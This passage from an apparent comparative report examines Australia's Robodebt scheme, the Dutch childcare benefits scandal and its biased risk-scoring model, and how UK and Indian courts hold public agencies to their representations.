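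The scheme began with a pilot in early 2015, according to the programme history of Services Australia, the agency that replaced DHS. But officials can find false debts in a pilot only if someone compares the debts with people's actual pay. If they measure how much money comes in, they will count a false debt as a success when a frightened person pays it.

The scheme also had faults outside the calculation. A trial of the letters could have shown how many went to old addresses and how many former recipients could still find their payslips. Benefits advisers and Centrelink's frontline staff knew how irregular their clients' work was. The *Report* of the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023) recommended that the government consult both groups before introducing new programmes and that it test new schemes with recipients in mind.

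These checks would have helped officials who did not know about the fault, but some Robodebt officials had known about the legal problem since 2014. The Cabinet proposal omitted the legal advice, and DSS later explained it away to the Ombudsman. Officials could have treated more test results the same way. The tribunal saw the problem repeatedly but could decide only the cases in front of it. Catherine Holmes, who led the Royal Commission, wrote of "dishonesty and collusion" to hide the scheme's lack of legal foundation, in a preface reprinted in Tasmanian Times' *Report* (2023).

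Several of the Royal Commission's recommendations therefore concern who sees the results of a check. The Commission wanted departments to attach any legal advice on the need for new legislation to the proposals they send to Cabinet ministers. It also recommended that department heads have a statutory duty to help the Ombudsman, and that tribunal decisions with wider implications for social security be published. The National Anti-Corruption Commission, which made no further recommendations, says the government has since made the recommended changes to the budget process and to how agencies respond to the Ombudsman.

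The Royal Commission asked the government to consider a single legal framework for automated decisions. Under it, people would have a clear route to challenge a decision, departments would explain in plain language how their systems work, and independent experts could examine the rules and algorithms. The Commission also suggested a body with power to monitor and audit such systems. In November 2023, the government accepted all of its recommendations, at least in principle. In *NACC’s report on Robodebt is cold comfort for impacted families* (March 2026), independent member of parliament Kate Chaney was still calling for stronger regulation of automated decisions.

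## What went wrong in the Dutch childcare benefits scandal?

For years, the Dutch tax authority treated thousands of parents as fraudsters, stopped their childcare benefit and reclaimed sums that many could not pay. Parents who challenged these debts usually lost, because until October 2019 the highest Dutch administrative court agreed with the authority that the law required full repayment. In Australia, by contrast, the government gave up on Robodebt's calculation when it faced a court judgment. The Dutch scandal, known as the *toeslagenaffaire*, brought down the government in January 2021.

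Software helped the Dutch tax authority choose whom to check, but a repayment rule that had nothing to do with software determined how much each family lost. People often call it an algorithm scandal, but that describes only part of what went wrong.

### Advances and the all-or-nothing rule

Childcare benefit covers part of what parents pay for registered childcare. About 583,000 households were receiving it when the Dutch data protection authority, Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens, investigated in 2020. Its report, *De verwerking van de nationaliteit van aanvragers van kinderopvangtoeslag*, describes how the payments worked. Parents could claim for childcare they had not yet used, and the tax authority paid an advance within eight weeks, before checking the claim. It worked out the final entitlement later and reclaimed any excess, usually long after the parent had spent the money. Politicians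 chose to pay first and check later when they designed the system.

The benefit never covered the whole bill, and parents had to pay the rest. The Staatscourant (2019), the government's official gazette, gives the example of a parent whose childcare provider bills her €10,000 for the year. She receives €9,000 in advances and should add €1,000 of her own, but she pays the provider only €9,500 and still owes it €500.

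Under the old rule, the tax authority would set her benefit for the year at zero and reclaim all €9,000. Under the proportional rule that replaced it, she is entitled to 90% of the €9,500 she paid, or €8,550, so she repays €450, one-twentieth as much.

Parents could lose their entire benefit for failing to prove their childcare costs, as well as for an unpaid contribution. Raad van State's *Lessen uit de kinderopvangtoeslagzaken* (2021), in which the Council of State reviewed its own rulings, covers parents who could prove only some of their costs and parents who could prove none. MPs later asked the government about a case in which the tax authority had refused a parent's whole benefit for 2013 over what the MPs called a relatively small difference.

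Parents whom the tax authority judged to have acted with intent or gross negligence were even worse off, because it refused them its usual payment plans.

### How the tax authority chose whom to check

From 2013 the authority used a *risk classification model*, a self-learning algorithm that scored applications by how likely they were to contain mistakes. It drew on dozens of indicators, such as how many children the applicant had. Staff then reviewed high-scoring applications by hand and decided whether the parent qualified. According to Amnesty International's *Xenophobic Machines* (2021), the system did not show them why an application had scored highly.

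The model, which did not calculate debts, exposed some parents to a check while others with the same gaps in their paperwork kept their benefit.

One of the indicators was whether the applicant had Dutch nationality. Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens' *Besluit tot boeteoplegging* (2021), the decision that fined the finance minister, explains that applicants with only foreign nationalities counted as non-Dutch. Combined with other indicators, non-Dutch status made a manual review more likely. The tax authority had added the indicator based on the results of earlier checks, which are weak evidence. If staff had checked foreign nationals more often, they would have found more mistakes among them even if everyone made mistakes at the same rate. The minister accepted that the indicator had no proper objective basis, and the tax authority stopped using it in October 2018.

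The Netherlands Institute for Human Rights later analysed every application from 2014 and 2018. It found that parents of foreign descent were on average up to twice as likely to be selected for checks, according to NL Times' *Ethnically diverse parents targeted far more often* (2022). The nationality indicator probably does not explain the whole gap, because the model counted people with both Dutch and another nationality as Dutch, while the Institute compared parents by descent. Other indicators may have acted as *proxies*, which are neutral-looking data, such as a postcode, that correlate with ethnicity.

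Staff also singled people out without the model. From 2013 a special team investigated organised benefit fraud, and officials routinely looked up the nationality of the people involved. The tax authority kept a blacklist of fraud "signals", some of them unsubstantiated. People on the list could not find out why they were there, and being on it raised their risk score, according to a news article archived by the AI Incident Database. Amnesty International's *Veelgestelde vragen over het rapport Xenofobe Machines* (2021) calls the model a small but important part of the scandal.

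### Biased selection, harsh repayment

A hypothetical example separates the effect of selecting families for checks from the effect of the repayment rule. In it, 100 of 2,000 families of Dutch descent and 100 of 2,000 families of foreign descent have each paid €500 too little of their contribution, like the parent in the gazette's example. Staff check 10% of the first group and 20% of the second. They find 10 of these families in the first group and 20 in the second, and reclaim €9,000 from each family, or €270,000 in all.

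Suppose the tax authority removes the bias and checks 15% of both groups. It finds 15 families in each. This ends the discrimination, but the 30 families still owe a total of €270,000. If it instead keeps the biased selection and adopts the proportional rule, the total falls to €13,500, but families of foreign descent remain twice as likely to be checked.

Biased selection harms parents even when they end up with no debt. A parent with perfect records still had to prove her innocence because of her nationality, and the authority sometimes stopped her benefit before she could.

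### The courts until October 2019

The Council of State, which hears final appeals in most disputes with the Dutch government, long read the benefits legislation as leaving no room for leniency. In July 2018 it rejected a woman's argument that reclaiming her 2014 advances for her two daughters' after-school care violated her right to private and family life, finding no interference with that right (Barkhuysen and Van Emmerik, 2019). Three months earlier, in *Čakarević*, the European Court of Human Rights had protected a Croatian woman from repaying benefits she had received by mistake.

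These rulings also affected parents who never went to court. In 2019 an official memo advised against generously granting the rejected claims in one group fraud investigation, on the grounds that the legislation and the case law left very little room to do so. The case law included a Council of State ruling from that April, which followed the court's reading of the statute.

The Council of State changed course in two rulings on 23 October 2019. In one, it interpreted the childcare legislation to let a parent who had paid part of the costs keep part of the benefit. In the other, it required the tax authority to weigh the parent's interests before deciding on recovery. The court explained that the many cases over the years had made clear how serious and widespread the financial consequences were (quoted in Drahmann and Jongkind, 2020). In its 2021 review, the court accepted that it had kept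 to its strict approach for too long.

The approach remained strict in some respects. In September 2020 the court found that bank transfers to a childcare centre were insufficient if they did not state what they were for. Drahmann and Jongkind (2021) also note that, unless Parliament changes the law, judges will not test certain fixed conditions in the childcare legislation for proportionality.

### What the inquiries found

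A committee of MPs questioned ministers and officials in public in November 2020. Its report, *Ongekend onrecht* ("Unprecedented injustice"), concluded that the treatment of parents had violated basic principles of the rule of law. It blamed the tax authority, Parliament for writing harsh legislation, and the administrative courts for upholding it. The government resigned a month after the report.

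A full parliamentary inquiry into fraud policy followed. Its 2024 report, *Blind voor mens en recht* ("Blind to people and the law"), extended the criticism to how the Netherlands had pursued benefit fraud over several decades and warned that similar scandals could still happen.

The data protection authority investigated the tax authority's use of nationality and found three unlawful practices: storing the second nationality of Dutch citizens, using nationality in the risk model, and using it to look for organised fraud. It judged the last two discriminatory and fined the tax authority €2.75 million for all three. Computable reports that the tax authority's systems still recorded a second nationality for 1.4 million people in May 2018. According to *Tijdlijn 5 jaar AVG* (2023), a timeline by the law firm Holla, the data protection authority fined the tax authority another €3.7 million in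 April 2022 over the blacklist, which had no legal basis and contained incorrect data.

The regulator's investigation began with a tip-off in April 2017. That July, the tax authority assured the regulator in writing that staff did not use nationality to select parents for extra checks. The head of the benefits department withdrew the statement in April 2019. The Commonwealth Ombudsman was misled in 2017 while looking into Robodebt.

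Amnesty called the model's design racial profiling. The data protection authority found discrimination by nationality, a narrower conclusion. Both objected that the system gave people higher risk scores for not being Dutch.

### Compensation and who counts as a victim

The government decided in 2020 to compensate victims, and at first expected a few thousand. By the end of 2025 it had assessed almost 70,000 applicants and recognised 43,753 of them, according to Tweede Kamer's *Lijst van vragen en antwoorden* (2026), a set of ministerial answers to the lower house of parliament. Each recognised victim receives at least €30,000. The average payment after a full assessment is about €40,400, and nearly 1,900 parents have received more than €90,000. The operation had cost about €6.9 billion by the end of 2025, out of a budget of more than €11 billion.

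Compensation has also been slow. An initial quick check turned away 14,805 parents whom a full assessment later recognised as victims. Courts set the compensation office a deadline for deciding a case 17,937 times, and it missed 14,083 of those deadlines. The government wants to finish by the end of 2027. But Dagblad010's *Vertraging dreigt bij toeslagenherstel, Palmen grijpt weer in* (2026) reports that the foundation handling most claims for further losses completes about 300 a month and needs to complete at least 675.

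The official total may not be a reliable count of the people harmed. In June 2026 the newspaper NRC, citing internal documents and seven sources close to the compensation operation, reported that at least 20,000 of those compensated were not victims. According to NL Times' *Some 20,000 parents wrongly compensated as victims of benefits scandal, sources say* (2026), the government had recognised these parents as victims because it believed the tax authority had stopped their benefit without first sending a letter, but records showed that many did get letters. The finance ministry did not expressly deny the report, but said it could not give a number without reassessing every file.

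Hart van Nederland's *Duizenden toeslagenouders kregen onterecht compensatie, hoeven niets terug te betalen* (2026) reports that the ministry is not asking people to return compensation they received by mistake. They can therefore keep at least €30,000, whereas parents who had received childcare benefit in good faith previously had to repay all of it because of a €500 shortfall.

More people may also gain a legal claim. On 25 November 2026 a court in The Hague held the state liable for harm to the children of an affected parent. Van Dijk, Ergin and Mathlouti (2026), in *Een uitspraak van de Rechtbank Den Haag*, have asked the government about the ruling.

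### Could protected trust have helped the parents?

Parents who spent their advances on childcare had relied on the state. Dutch law protects some reliance through the *vertrouwensbeginsel* (principle of protected trust), its closest equivalent to legitimate expectation.

The traditional test, summarised in an annex to an advocate general's opinion published by the Raad van State (2019), was strict. The person needed a concrete, unambiguous undertaking from someone with the power to give it. Even someone acting in good faith could lose if they should have realised that the agency was making a mistake.

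On 29 May 2019, in a dispute about a rooftop extension in Amsterdam, the Council of State restated the principle. VNG's *Het vertrouwensbeginsel in het privaatrecht* (2022), a guide from the association of Dutch municipalities, sets out the court's three steps:

1. The court asks whether the official's words or conduct amount to an undertaking.
2. It asks whether the person had good reason to think the official was expressing the view of the body with power to decide. The official no longer needs to have that power.
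3. It weighs the person's trust against other interests, which can prevail.

If other interests prevail, the agency may have to compensate the person for harm they suffered because of their trust. Van de Sande, a lawyer who has written about the ruling, says the agency must include any compensation in the same decision.

Most parents would probably have failed at step 1. An advance is based on an estimate and followed by a final assessment, so it is hard to read as a promise that the parent may keep the money. In the English case, K had also received repeated answers from officials who knew the facts.

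A Dutch parent with a similar record would have had a better claim. If the parent in the gazette's example had told the tax authority by phone that she was €500 behind, and an official had said this would not affect her benefit, she could have argued after May 2019 that this was an undertaking and that she had good reason to think the official spoke for the authority. Step 3 would have been difficult, because until October the Council of State thought the legislation required full recovery, and she would have been asking it to put an official's word above the statute.

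A claim for damages might have served her better. If the official had told her the truth, she could have paid the missing €500 and kept her benefit. Her loss from trusting the official is therefore close to the whole €9,000. But she would need evidence of the call, and the tax authority could argue that she should have known she had to pay her contribution.

Few parents had anything like that to rely on, and the restatement came only five months before the court dropped the all-or-nothing rule. The October rulings helped far more people because a parent only had to show that the consequences were out of proportion to the fault, regardless of what anyone had told them.

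### What a check before launch could have changed

A reviewer who read the model's list of indicators would have seen nationality on it. Data protection law already required the tax authority to show that it needed this information, and when the regulator asked, the authority could not. The tax authority could also have tested the model for bias by comparing how often it selected different groups, as Amsterdam later did in a trial of Smart Check, a model for screening welfare applications. Checking a random sample of claims would have shown whether foreign nationals made more mistakes.

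The timing of a test would have mattered, though. The regulator established that the model, which started in 2013, used nationality from at least March 2016. If the tax authority added the indicator after launch, a test in 2013 would have missed it. A self-learning model can also change as it processes new cases, so its first test results can become outdated.

None of these tests would have covered the repayment rule. An accuracy test could even have made the tax authority more confident. In the invented example, a model that found all 200 families who had underpaid would have got a perfect score, and the authority would have reclaimed €1.8 million from them when they had underpaid by €100,000 in total.

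Finding that problem required following a selected claim through to the final bill. The tax authority knew what parents had received and what it was reclaiming, so it could have taken a year of past claims, applied the rule, and counted the families who would owe thousands of euros because of a few hundred. The Council of State saw the same pattern only after years of individual appeals.

The best time for that exercise was before the legislation behind the benefit took effect in 2005, eight years before the model was introduced. A review of the software alone would have come too late, and its reviewers could easily have treated the repayment rule as someone else's responsibility. Reviewers would also have needed the power to change the rule or to delay the model until Parliament changed it. The Robodebt lawyers found the legal problem before launch, but their advice never reached Cabinet.

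Testing the model would not have stopped officials from looking up nationalities by hand, refusing payment plans or giving the regulator a false answer, or changed how judges read the statute. Parents needed someone to look at their evidence before the payments stopped, and an appeal that could reduce the debt.

A Dutch court halted SyRI, a separate system for detecting welfare fraud, in 2020, but the tax authority's own selection tools have still not been fully checked. In August 2025 the data protection authority was still asking the tax authority for a plan to test them against the EU's limits on automated decisions, according to the Ministerie van Financiën's *Reactie n.a.v. brief AP over geautomatiseerde selectie en het voorkomen van discriminatie* (2025).

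## When does UK law hold an agency to what it told someone?

UK courts sometimes stop an agency from going back on what it told someone, even when the agency was wrong. K, the universal credit claimant, won this way in 2023, but most such claims fail. In *George Martin & Ors v The Chancellor of the Exchequer & Anor* (2026), the High Court described a two-part test. The claimant must show that the agency's words or conduct created a legitimate expectation. The court then decides whether it would be unfair to let the agency frustrate that expectation.

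### What the claimant has to prove

A representation can bind an agency only if it is "clear, unambiguous and devoid of relevant qualification". Lord Justice Bingham set this standard in *MFK Underwriting*, in which investors claimed that the tax authority had agreed to tax their returns on certain bonds as capital, not income. They lost because the authority had not clearly agreed to do so.

Judges ask how the people who received a statement would reasonably have understood it. In *Hargreaves*, prisoners expected to qualify for home leave after serving a third of their sentences, but the Home Secretary raised the threshold to half. The Court of Appeal read the agreement the prisoners had signed as an ordinary prisoner would have. It provided only that they could have leave once they became eligible, and gave no date, so they had no expectation that the court could protect.

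The claimant must have told the agency everything relevant. Bingham said a taxpayer who wants to hold the authority to its answer must have put "all his cards face upwards on the table". Williams applies the same rule to benefits. A claimant who leaves out a fact cannot hold DWP to its later confirmation of the award, because staff were answering a question about different circumstances.

Claimants do not strictly have to prove detrimental reliance. The Supreme Court held in *Finucane* (2019) that a person can have a legitimate expectation without having suffered a detriment, although any reliance affects whether breaking the promise is fair. Detrimental reliance still matters in practice. A judge in *Begbie* (2000) called cases without it "very much the exception", and the law firm Pinsent Masons' *Legitimate expectation as a ground for judicial review* advises claimants to be ready to prove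 both reliance and detriment.

### When an agency may still break its word

A court may refuse to enforce an expectation even when someone has proved it. In the *GCHQ* case of 1984, the government had banned trade unions at its intelligence-gathering centre without consulting staff. The House of Lords, then the UK's highest court, accepted that past practice gave staff a legitimate expectation of consultation, but held that national security outweighed it.

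*Coughlan* (1999) established that courts can also protect an expectation of a benefit. A health authority persuaded Mrs Coughlan, who was severely disabled, and a few other patients to move to a new facility, Mardon House, by promising them a home there for life. The authority later decided to close the building. The Court of Appeal held that breaking the promise would be an abuse of power.

The court distinguished three ways of dealing with an earlier promise or policy. Sometimes the agency need only take it into account before departing from it, and sometimes the agency must consult people first. Where the agency has promised a benefit, the court may itself weigh the unfairness to the claimant against the agency's reasons for breaking the promise. Mrs Coughlan received this last, strongest protection, partly because the authority had made its promise to so few people that the promise resembled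 a contract.

Alison Young, a Cambridge law professor, explains in *Stuck at a Crossroad* that the boundaries between these responses are loose. In *Bibi* (2001), a London council told a homeless family that it would give them permanent housing within 18 months, because it wrongly believed the law required this. The Court of Appeal agreed that the family had an expectation of a home, but ordered the council only to take the promise into account when it allocated housing. If the court had ordered the council to give the family the next suitable home, the court would have been deciding who should go first in the queue.

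Once a claimant proves that an agency made a clear promise, the agency has to justify breaking it. The Privy Council, a London court that hears appeals from some Commonwealth countries, took this approach in *Paponette*. The government of Trinidad and Tobago had promised taxi operators that a competitor would not control their new terminal, then gave the competitor control. The operators won after the government offered the court no evidence of why it had done so. In *Nadarajah* (2005), Lord Justice Laws suggested that an agency should be able to break a promise only where its legal duty requires it to or where breaking the promise is a proportionate way to pursue a legitimate public aim.

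Judges decide for themselves whether breaking a clear promise is fair, instead of simply deferring to officials. The Supreme Court said in *Finucane* that "the court is the arbiter of fairness in this context".

### Why most claims fail

Many claimants rely on a general policy, which governments are usually free to change. In *Findlay*, the Home Secretary tightened the rules on parole after prisoners had begun their sentences. The court held that a prisoner could expect only that officials would consider his case under whatever lawful policy was in force when they considered it.

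The farmers in the 2026 case had a similar problem. In October 2024 the government announced a cap on inheritance tax relief for farms and family businesses, then consulted only on how it would apply to property held in trusts. Two farmers and a campaign group argued that government papers from 2010, 2011 and 2017 had promised a consultation on the change itself.

Lady Justice Whipple found no clear promise in any of the government's statements. The government had undertaken to consult "where possible", had reserved the right to depart from its own framework, and had said it would generally not consult on straightforward changes to rates, allowances and thresholds. She called these commitments essentially political, meaning that the remedy for breaking them lies in politics rather than the courts. She also held that the claimants had sued too late.

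Courts may let a government break even a clear promise when policy changes on a major political or economic question. After the 2008 financial crisis, the government of Trinidad and Tobago promised to support the policyholders of a failing insurance company. The Privy Council held in *United Policyholders* (2016) that a later government could depart from whatever guarantees its predecessor had given. In *Finucane*, the UK government had promised a public inquiry into the murder of Patrick Finucane, a Belfast solicitor. The Supreme Court accepted that the promise was clear, but allowed ministers to choose a more limited review because they had made a genuine policy decision.

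Courts will also not enforce a promise that is beyond an agency's legal powers (ultra vires), because otherwise an agency could give itself new powers by making promises. The legal scholar Christopher Forsyth, whose work Young discusses, called a body that could do this a "legal horror". This rule does not automatically apply when the agency had the power but the official who made the promise did not.

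### How K won

DWP knew the facts of K's case and made a specific representation to her about her own award. She queried the payments for her son four times, according to *High Court Allows Judicial Review Claim on Universal Credit Overpayment Recovery* (2023), published by Garden Court North Chambers, the chambers of one of her barristers. DWP repeatedly told her that she was entitled to the money, then demanded £8,623.20 back.

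A universal credit claimant tried six times to resolve a dispute over an overpayment before she went to the High Court. Spicker (2023), in *Discretion in overpayment recovery*, lists a complaint, an internal review, an appeal to a tribunal and three requests for DWP to waive the debt. When she first asked for a waiver, an official told her that nobody at universal credit could reconsider the overpayment because she had exhausted every route. Mrs Justice Steyn called this statement "manifestly unlawful".

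DWP considered a waiver only after K's lawyers threatened to sue. It refused three times, saying she had not provided enough medical and financial evidence, although she had sent letters from her GP and her family's social worker and a full breakdown of her income and spending.

Steyn found all three refusals unlawful. Officials had not properly considered how the overpayment arose, or that K had acted in good faith and kept checking. She also found that DWP's reasoning on whether recovery was in the public interest, and whether K had relied on the payments to her detriment, was so poor that it robbed the decision of logic.

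DWP could have responded to those findings by making the same decision again with better reasons. K's legitimate expectation gave her more protection. Steyn held that DWP had clearly and unambiguously represented that K was entitled to the money, and then decided for herself whether it was fair to recover it. She considered K's detrimental reliance, the years of deductions K faced, and K's already poor health and finances. She concluded that fairness "clearly" required the court to protect K's expectation.

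#### Why the officials' mistake about the law did not matter

DWP argued that its staff's mistaken statements could not bind it to act against the benefit regulations, which gave K no entitlement for a son on an apprenticeship. The objection was serious because courts will not make an agency do what the law forbids.

But K wanted only to keep what DWP had already paid her. If she had discovered the mistake while DWP was still paying her, she could not have used her expectation to secure the next payment.

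Recovery falls under a different law, section 71ZB of the Social Security Administration Act 1992, which provides that the minister "may" recover overpaid universal credit. DWP therefore had a power to recover the money but no duty to do so, and could lawfully let K keep it. If Parliament had written "must", K's claim would almost certainly have failed, however many times staff had reassured her.

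Under the older rules for other benefits, DWP could generally recover an overpayment only if the claimant had misrepresented or failed to disclose something. Section 71ZB removed that protection for universal credit, which Steyn said made the discretion to waive recovery "of crucial importance".

#### The unpublished waiver policy and the equality duty

DWP had a published guide to recovering overpayments and an unpublished guide for the staff who decided on waivers. Parts of the unpublished guide were more favourable to claimants, but K's lawyers learned about it only during the litigation. Steyn held that DWP had acted unlawfully by not publishing it, because people applying for a waiver could not make a proper case from the public guide alone.

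K also argued that the waiver policy itself was unlawful, but lost on that point. DWP could reserve waivers for exceptional cases, as long as officials considered each person's circumstances. Spicker doubts that they do. He argues that DWP has long controlled discretion through national rules, and that "exceptional" in social security has never meant "individual". Under the unpublished guide, the cause of an overpayment was usually not enough on its own to justify a waiver.

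DWP breached the public sector equality duty when it changed its published guide in 2022. There were grounds to suspect that the policy was harsher on disabled people, particularly those with mental health problems, but DWP had neither analysed this nor monitored who was receiving waivers. Steyn held that a public body must make reasonable enquiries whenever it has grounds to suspect such an effect, and cannot wait until the effect is obvious.

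DWP did not appeal. It rewrote the published guide and merged the unpublished one into it. According to a template letter for advisers from the Child Poverty Action Group (CPAG), officials should now consider what DWP told the claimant and whether the claimant relied on the overpayment.

#### How rarely DWP waived a debt

When Parliament was considering universal credit, Chris Grayling, then a DWP minister, told it that in many cases the government did not intend to recover money it had overpaid through official error. Claimants could hardly have enforced that statement, because a qualification like "in many cases" defeats a legitimate expectation.

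DWP granted about ten waivers in 2020/21, roughly one for every 34,000 overpayments caused by official error, based on Public Law Project's count of 337,000. Garden Court North Chambers, citing the same paragraph of the judgment, gives 370,000 claimants and a total of £228 million. On either count, the average overpayment was between £600 and £700, far less than K's debt and probably too little for most people to consider going to court.

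Spicker reports only 190 requests for a waiver over three years, of which DWP granted 15. Even if it had granted them all, nearly everyone affected by an official error would still have been liable to repay. Claimants had to ask for a waiver themselves, and K's experience suggests that staff may have told some who did that it was impossible. Williams adds that DWP's policy was not to refund what it had recovered before granting a waiver, so claimants who asked late could lose money.

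Steyn expected few people to meet what she called the "high threshold" for a legitimate expectation. Garden Court North Chambers treats this as a passing remark that later cases may not confirm. But most people whose benefit is wrong have no reason to query it, so they are unlikely to have received the kind of specific reassurance that K did.

### Why a tribunal cannot cancel the debt

IL, a former university lecturer with multiple sclerosis, had no such reassurance. He declared his occupational pension when he claimed employment and support allowance, a benefit for people whose health limits their ability to work. DWP did not ask for details of the pension until about 17 months into the award. It then decided he had never been entitled to the benefit and told him to repay £8,835.87, which covered almost 19 months of payments. It was recovering the debt at £200 a month.

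The First-tier Tribunal, which hears benefit appeals, decided in April 2023 that DWP could not recover the money. It relied partly on K's case, which the High Court had decided two months earlier. The judge reasoned that a tribunal takes DWP's place when it hears an appeal, so it could make any decision that DWP could, including a waiver.

The Upper Tribunal overturned this in June 2025 in *The Secretary of State for Work and Pensions v IL* (2025). A tribunal can decide in DWP's place only those questions that Parliament allows claimants to appeal. For universal credit and the newer versions of jobseeker's allowance and employment and support allowance, claimants can appeal against the decision that they were not entitled to the benefit and against the amount of the overpayment, but not against the decision to recover it.

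Someone in IL's position must therefore ask DWP to waive the debt and, if it refuses, apply to the High Court for judicial review. DWP's barrister told the Upper Tribunal that IL should have done this. Ms D, IL's former wife and representative, replied that he had no way of knowing that. He had spent more than two years on an appeal that the tribunal had no power to allow.

IL might have struggled in the High Court too. DWP's barrister described K's case as fairly extreme and thought it quite unlikely that DWP had ever expressly told IL he could keep the money. IL could have argued that nineteen months of payments after he declared his pension amounted to a representation. But K had both payments and repeated answers from staff, so her case does not settle whether payments alone are enough. The European Court of Human Rights gave more weight to continued payments in *Čakarević*.

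Lawyers also differ on how much K gained. The Upper Tribunal thought the High Court's ruling required DWP to decide again whether to waive her debt, while Williams and Public Law Project read it as preventing recovery. Both may be right. Steyn set aside the three refusals, which left DWP to make a new decision, but she had also held that recovering the money would be unlawful, so DWP could lawfully decide only to waive the debt.

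### Relying on published tax guidance

Taxpayers who follow HMRC's published guidance can later find that HMRC no longer agrees with it. They have a harder case than K because HMRC wrote the guidance for everyone. These cases also matter for GOV.UK Chat, which draws its answers from published guidance.

In *Gaines-Cooper* (2011), taxpayers had relied on IR20, HMRC's booklet about when someone counted as living in the UK for tax purposes. They believed they were non-resident under it, but HMRC disagreed. The Supreme Court rejected their claim. According to Pinsent Masons, the court held that the booklet was only guidance and that taxpayers had to make sure of the legal position themselves. Lord Mance dissented, saying that HMRC must have meant the booklet to be "useful as well as reliable".

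Even clear guidance may not bind an agency. In *Hely-Hutchinson* (2017), the Court of Appeal held that if HMRC decides its guidance was legally wrong, taxpayers can hold it to that guidance only where departing from it would be "so unfair as to amount to an abuse of power" (quoted in Ross Martin's *Legitimate expectation on HMRC's guidance*).

*Aozora* (2019) shows how demanding that standard is. Aozora, a UK company, claimed relief for foreign tax based on a statement in HMRC's International Manual. HMRC refused it and argued that the statement was not clear enough to create an expectation. The Court of Appeal rejected that argument, as Tax Adviser's *Stuck in second gear* explains, but said the company had to show a high degree of unfairness.

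Aozora had not relied on HMRC's manual in any substantive way, according to RPC's *Aozora GMAC Investment Ltd* (2019), a law firm's note on the case. The company had specialist tax advisers, and Tax Journal's *Legitimate expectation and specialist tax advice* reports that the court thought they were at no great disadvantage to HMRC in working out the law for themselves. By the same reasoning, someone with no adviser and only the official guidance to go on should have a stronger argument about unfairness, but would still have to show that the guidance was clear and covered their situation.

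A taxpayer can sometimes win without proving a legitimate expectation. Hotelbeds, which sells hotel accommodation, wanted to deduct VAT for which it lacked valid invoices. HMRC had published guidance saying its staff would consider other evidence. According to JHA's *Case summary R on the application of Hotelbeds UK Limited v HMRC*, the company argued in the High Court in 2025 that HMRC had failed to apply this guidance or, alternatively, had breached the company's legitimate expectation. The court held that some of HMRC's refusals were unfair and unreasonable. The law firm CMS notes that the judgment did not depend on legitimate expectation, and suggests that inconsistencies in HMRC's guidance may explain why.

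In 2025 the High Court allowed a taxpayer named Houldsworth to proceed with a claim that the IR20 booklet created a legitimate expectation that HMRC would treat him as non-resident while he worked full-time abroad. Mehmood (2025), in *Judicial Review Granted Over HMRC IR20 Residency Guidance*, thinks this strengthens the position of taxpayers facing similar tax bills. But permission to proceed means only that the claim is arguable. To win, Houldsworth will probably have to persuade a judge that the booklet was clearer about full-time work abroad than about the circumstances in *Gaines-Cooper*.

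## When does Indian law hold the state to its word?

Indian courts let businesses sue on government promises more readily than English courts do. Two doctrines, promissory estoppel and legitimate expectation, support such claims. Judges have developed both mostly in disputes over tax breaks, tenders and recruitment.

An Act of Parliament entitles poor households to subsidised food. A woman who loses hers because software has linked her to someone else's car may therefore not need to show that anyone promised it to her.

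### Promissory estoppel

In English private law, promissory estoppel is mainly a defence. It can stop a creditor from collecting a debt he promised to forgo, but it does not usually let someone sue on a promise for which she gave nothing in return.

The Supreme Court of India began to take a broader view in *Anglo-Afghan Agencies* (1968). The government had published a scheme that let textile exporters import raw materials up to the full value of the goods they sold abroad. A firm exported woollen goods to Afghanistan but received permission to import raw materials worth less than half their value. The government argued that the scheme was only an administrative arrangement, but the court held the government to what it had published.

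In *Motilal Padampat* (1979), Uttar Pradesh announced that new factories would pay no sales tax for three years. A company checked this with officials, borrowed money and built a plant to make cooking fat. The state first reduced the concession and then withdrew it. Justice Bhagwati held that the promise bound the state although the company had given nothing in return, and that promissory estoppel could itself be a ground for suing.

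The Supreme Court of India (2026) listed the conditions for holding the state to a promise in May, in a case about Himachal Pradesh's industrial policy. The state must have made a clear and unequivocal promise, knowing or intending that someone would act on it. The claimant must have changed her position by acting on it, for example by investing or taking on debts, but she does not have to prove a loss.

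A promise cannot override a statute. Kerala told investors in 1986 that new hotels would be exempt from building tax, and a company finished its hotel by 1991. The legislature gave the government power to grant the exemption in November 1990 and removed that power in March 1993. The court said in *Manuelsons Hotels* that it could not order a legislature to change a tax law. But it found that the government had acted arbitrarily by not granting the exemption while it had the power, so the company could claim the exemption for that period. K's case in England depended on a similar point, since DWP could choose whether to recover her debt.

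The state can also be released from a promise if it proves that an overriding public interest requires this. Judges have varied in how much proof they demand, and Saha (2023), in *Promissory Estoppel Revisited*, calls the doctrine's development in India "somewhat unprincipled".

### Legitimate expectation and Article 14

As in England, someone can have a legitimate expectation without having acted on it. Suppose a state promises a tax rebate to all factories in a district. A company that builds a factory because of the promise can rely on promissory estoppel, but one that built its factory years earlier did not act on the promise, so it would have to argue legitimate expectation.

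Indian courts base the doctrine of legitimate expectation on Article 14 of the Constitution, which guarantees equality before the law and which they read as a ban on arbitrary state action. In *Food Corporation of India v Kamdhenu Cattle Feed Industries* (1993), a state body invited bids for damaged grain, found the highest one too low and negotiated with all the bidders. The highest bidder sued and lost. But Justice Verma held that everyone may legitimately expect fair treatment from the state, and that a decision can be arbitrary if the official doesn't give that expectation proper weight. Officials must therefore consider the expectation, but it is not an enforceable right in itself.

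*Punjab Communications* (1999) distinguished procedural from substantive expectations. The court said that a substantive expectation can arise when officials promise a benefit or when someone already receiving a benefit expects it to continue. The second ground helps a pensioner who was never promised anything. However, the court required the claimant to have relied on the representation and suffered for it, which made the doctrine almost the same as promissory estoppel.

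The Supreme Court of India (2020) distinguished legitimate expectation from promissory estoppel in *Brahmputra Metallics*. Jharkhand's 2012 industrial policy promised companies a 50% rebate on electricity duty for five years, with the necessary legal notice to follow within a month. The state issued the notice in January 2015, after much of the five years had passed, and did not apply it retroactively. It gave no reason for the delay, and the court held that it had violated Article 14. Justice Chandrachud wrote that the state must drop the "colonial notion" that it hands out benefits as it pleases. He also quoted the English court's warning in *Bibi* that requiring proof of concrete loss would disadvantage "the weakest in society", because people with no other options often cannot change their plans in response to a promise.

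A five-judge bench of the Supreme Court of India settled the current test in *Sivanandan C T v. High Court of Kerala* (2023). The High Court had recruited district judges through written papers worth 300 marks and an interview worth 50. Its published scheme said the interview would have no minimum mark, but the High Court imposed one after holding the interviews. As a result, some candidates lost out to people with lower total marks.

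Under the test, a claimant must show that her expectation was legitimate and that denying it violated Article 14. The state must then produce evidence that its decision was in the public interest. The High Court wanted judges with practical wisdom as well as book learning. The Supreme Court thought this aim compelling, but the rules in force did not allow the change.

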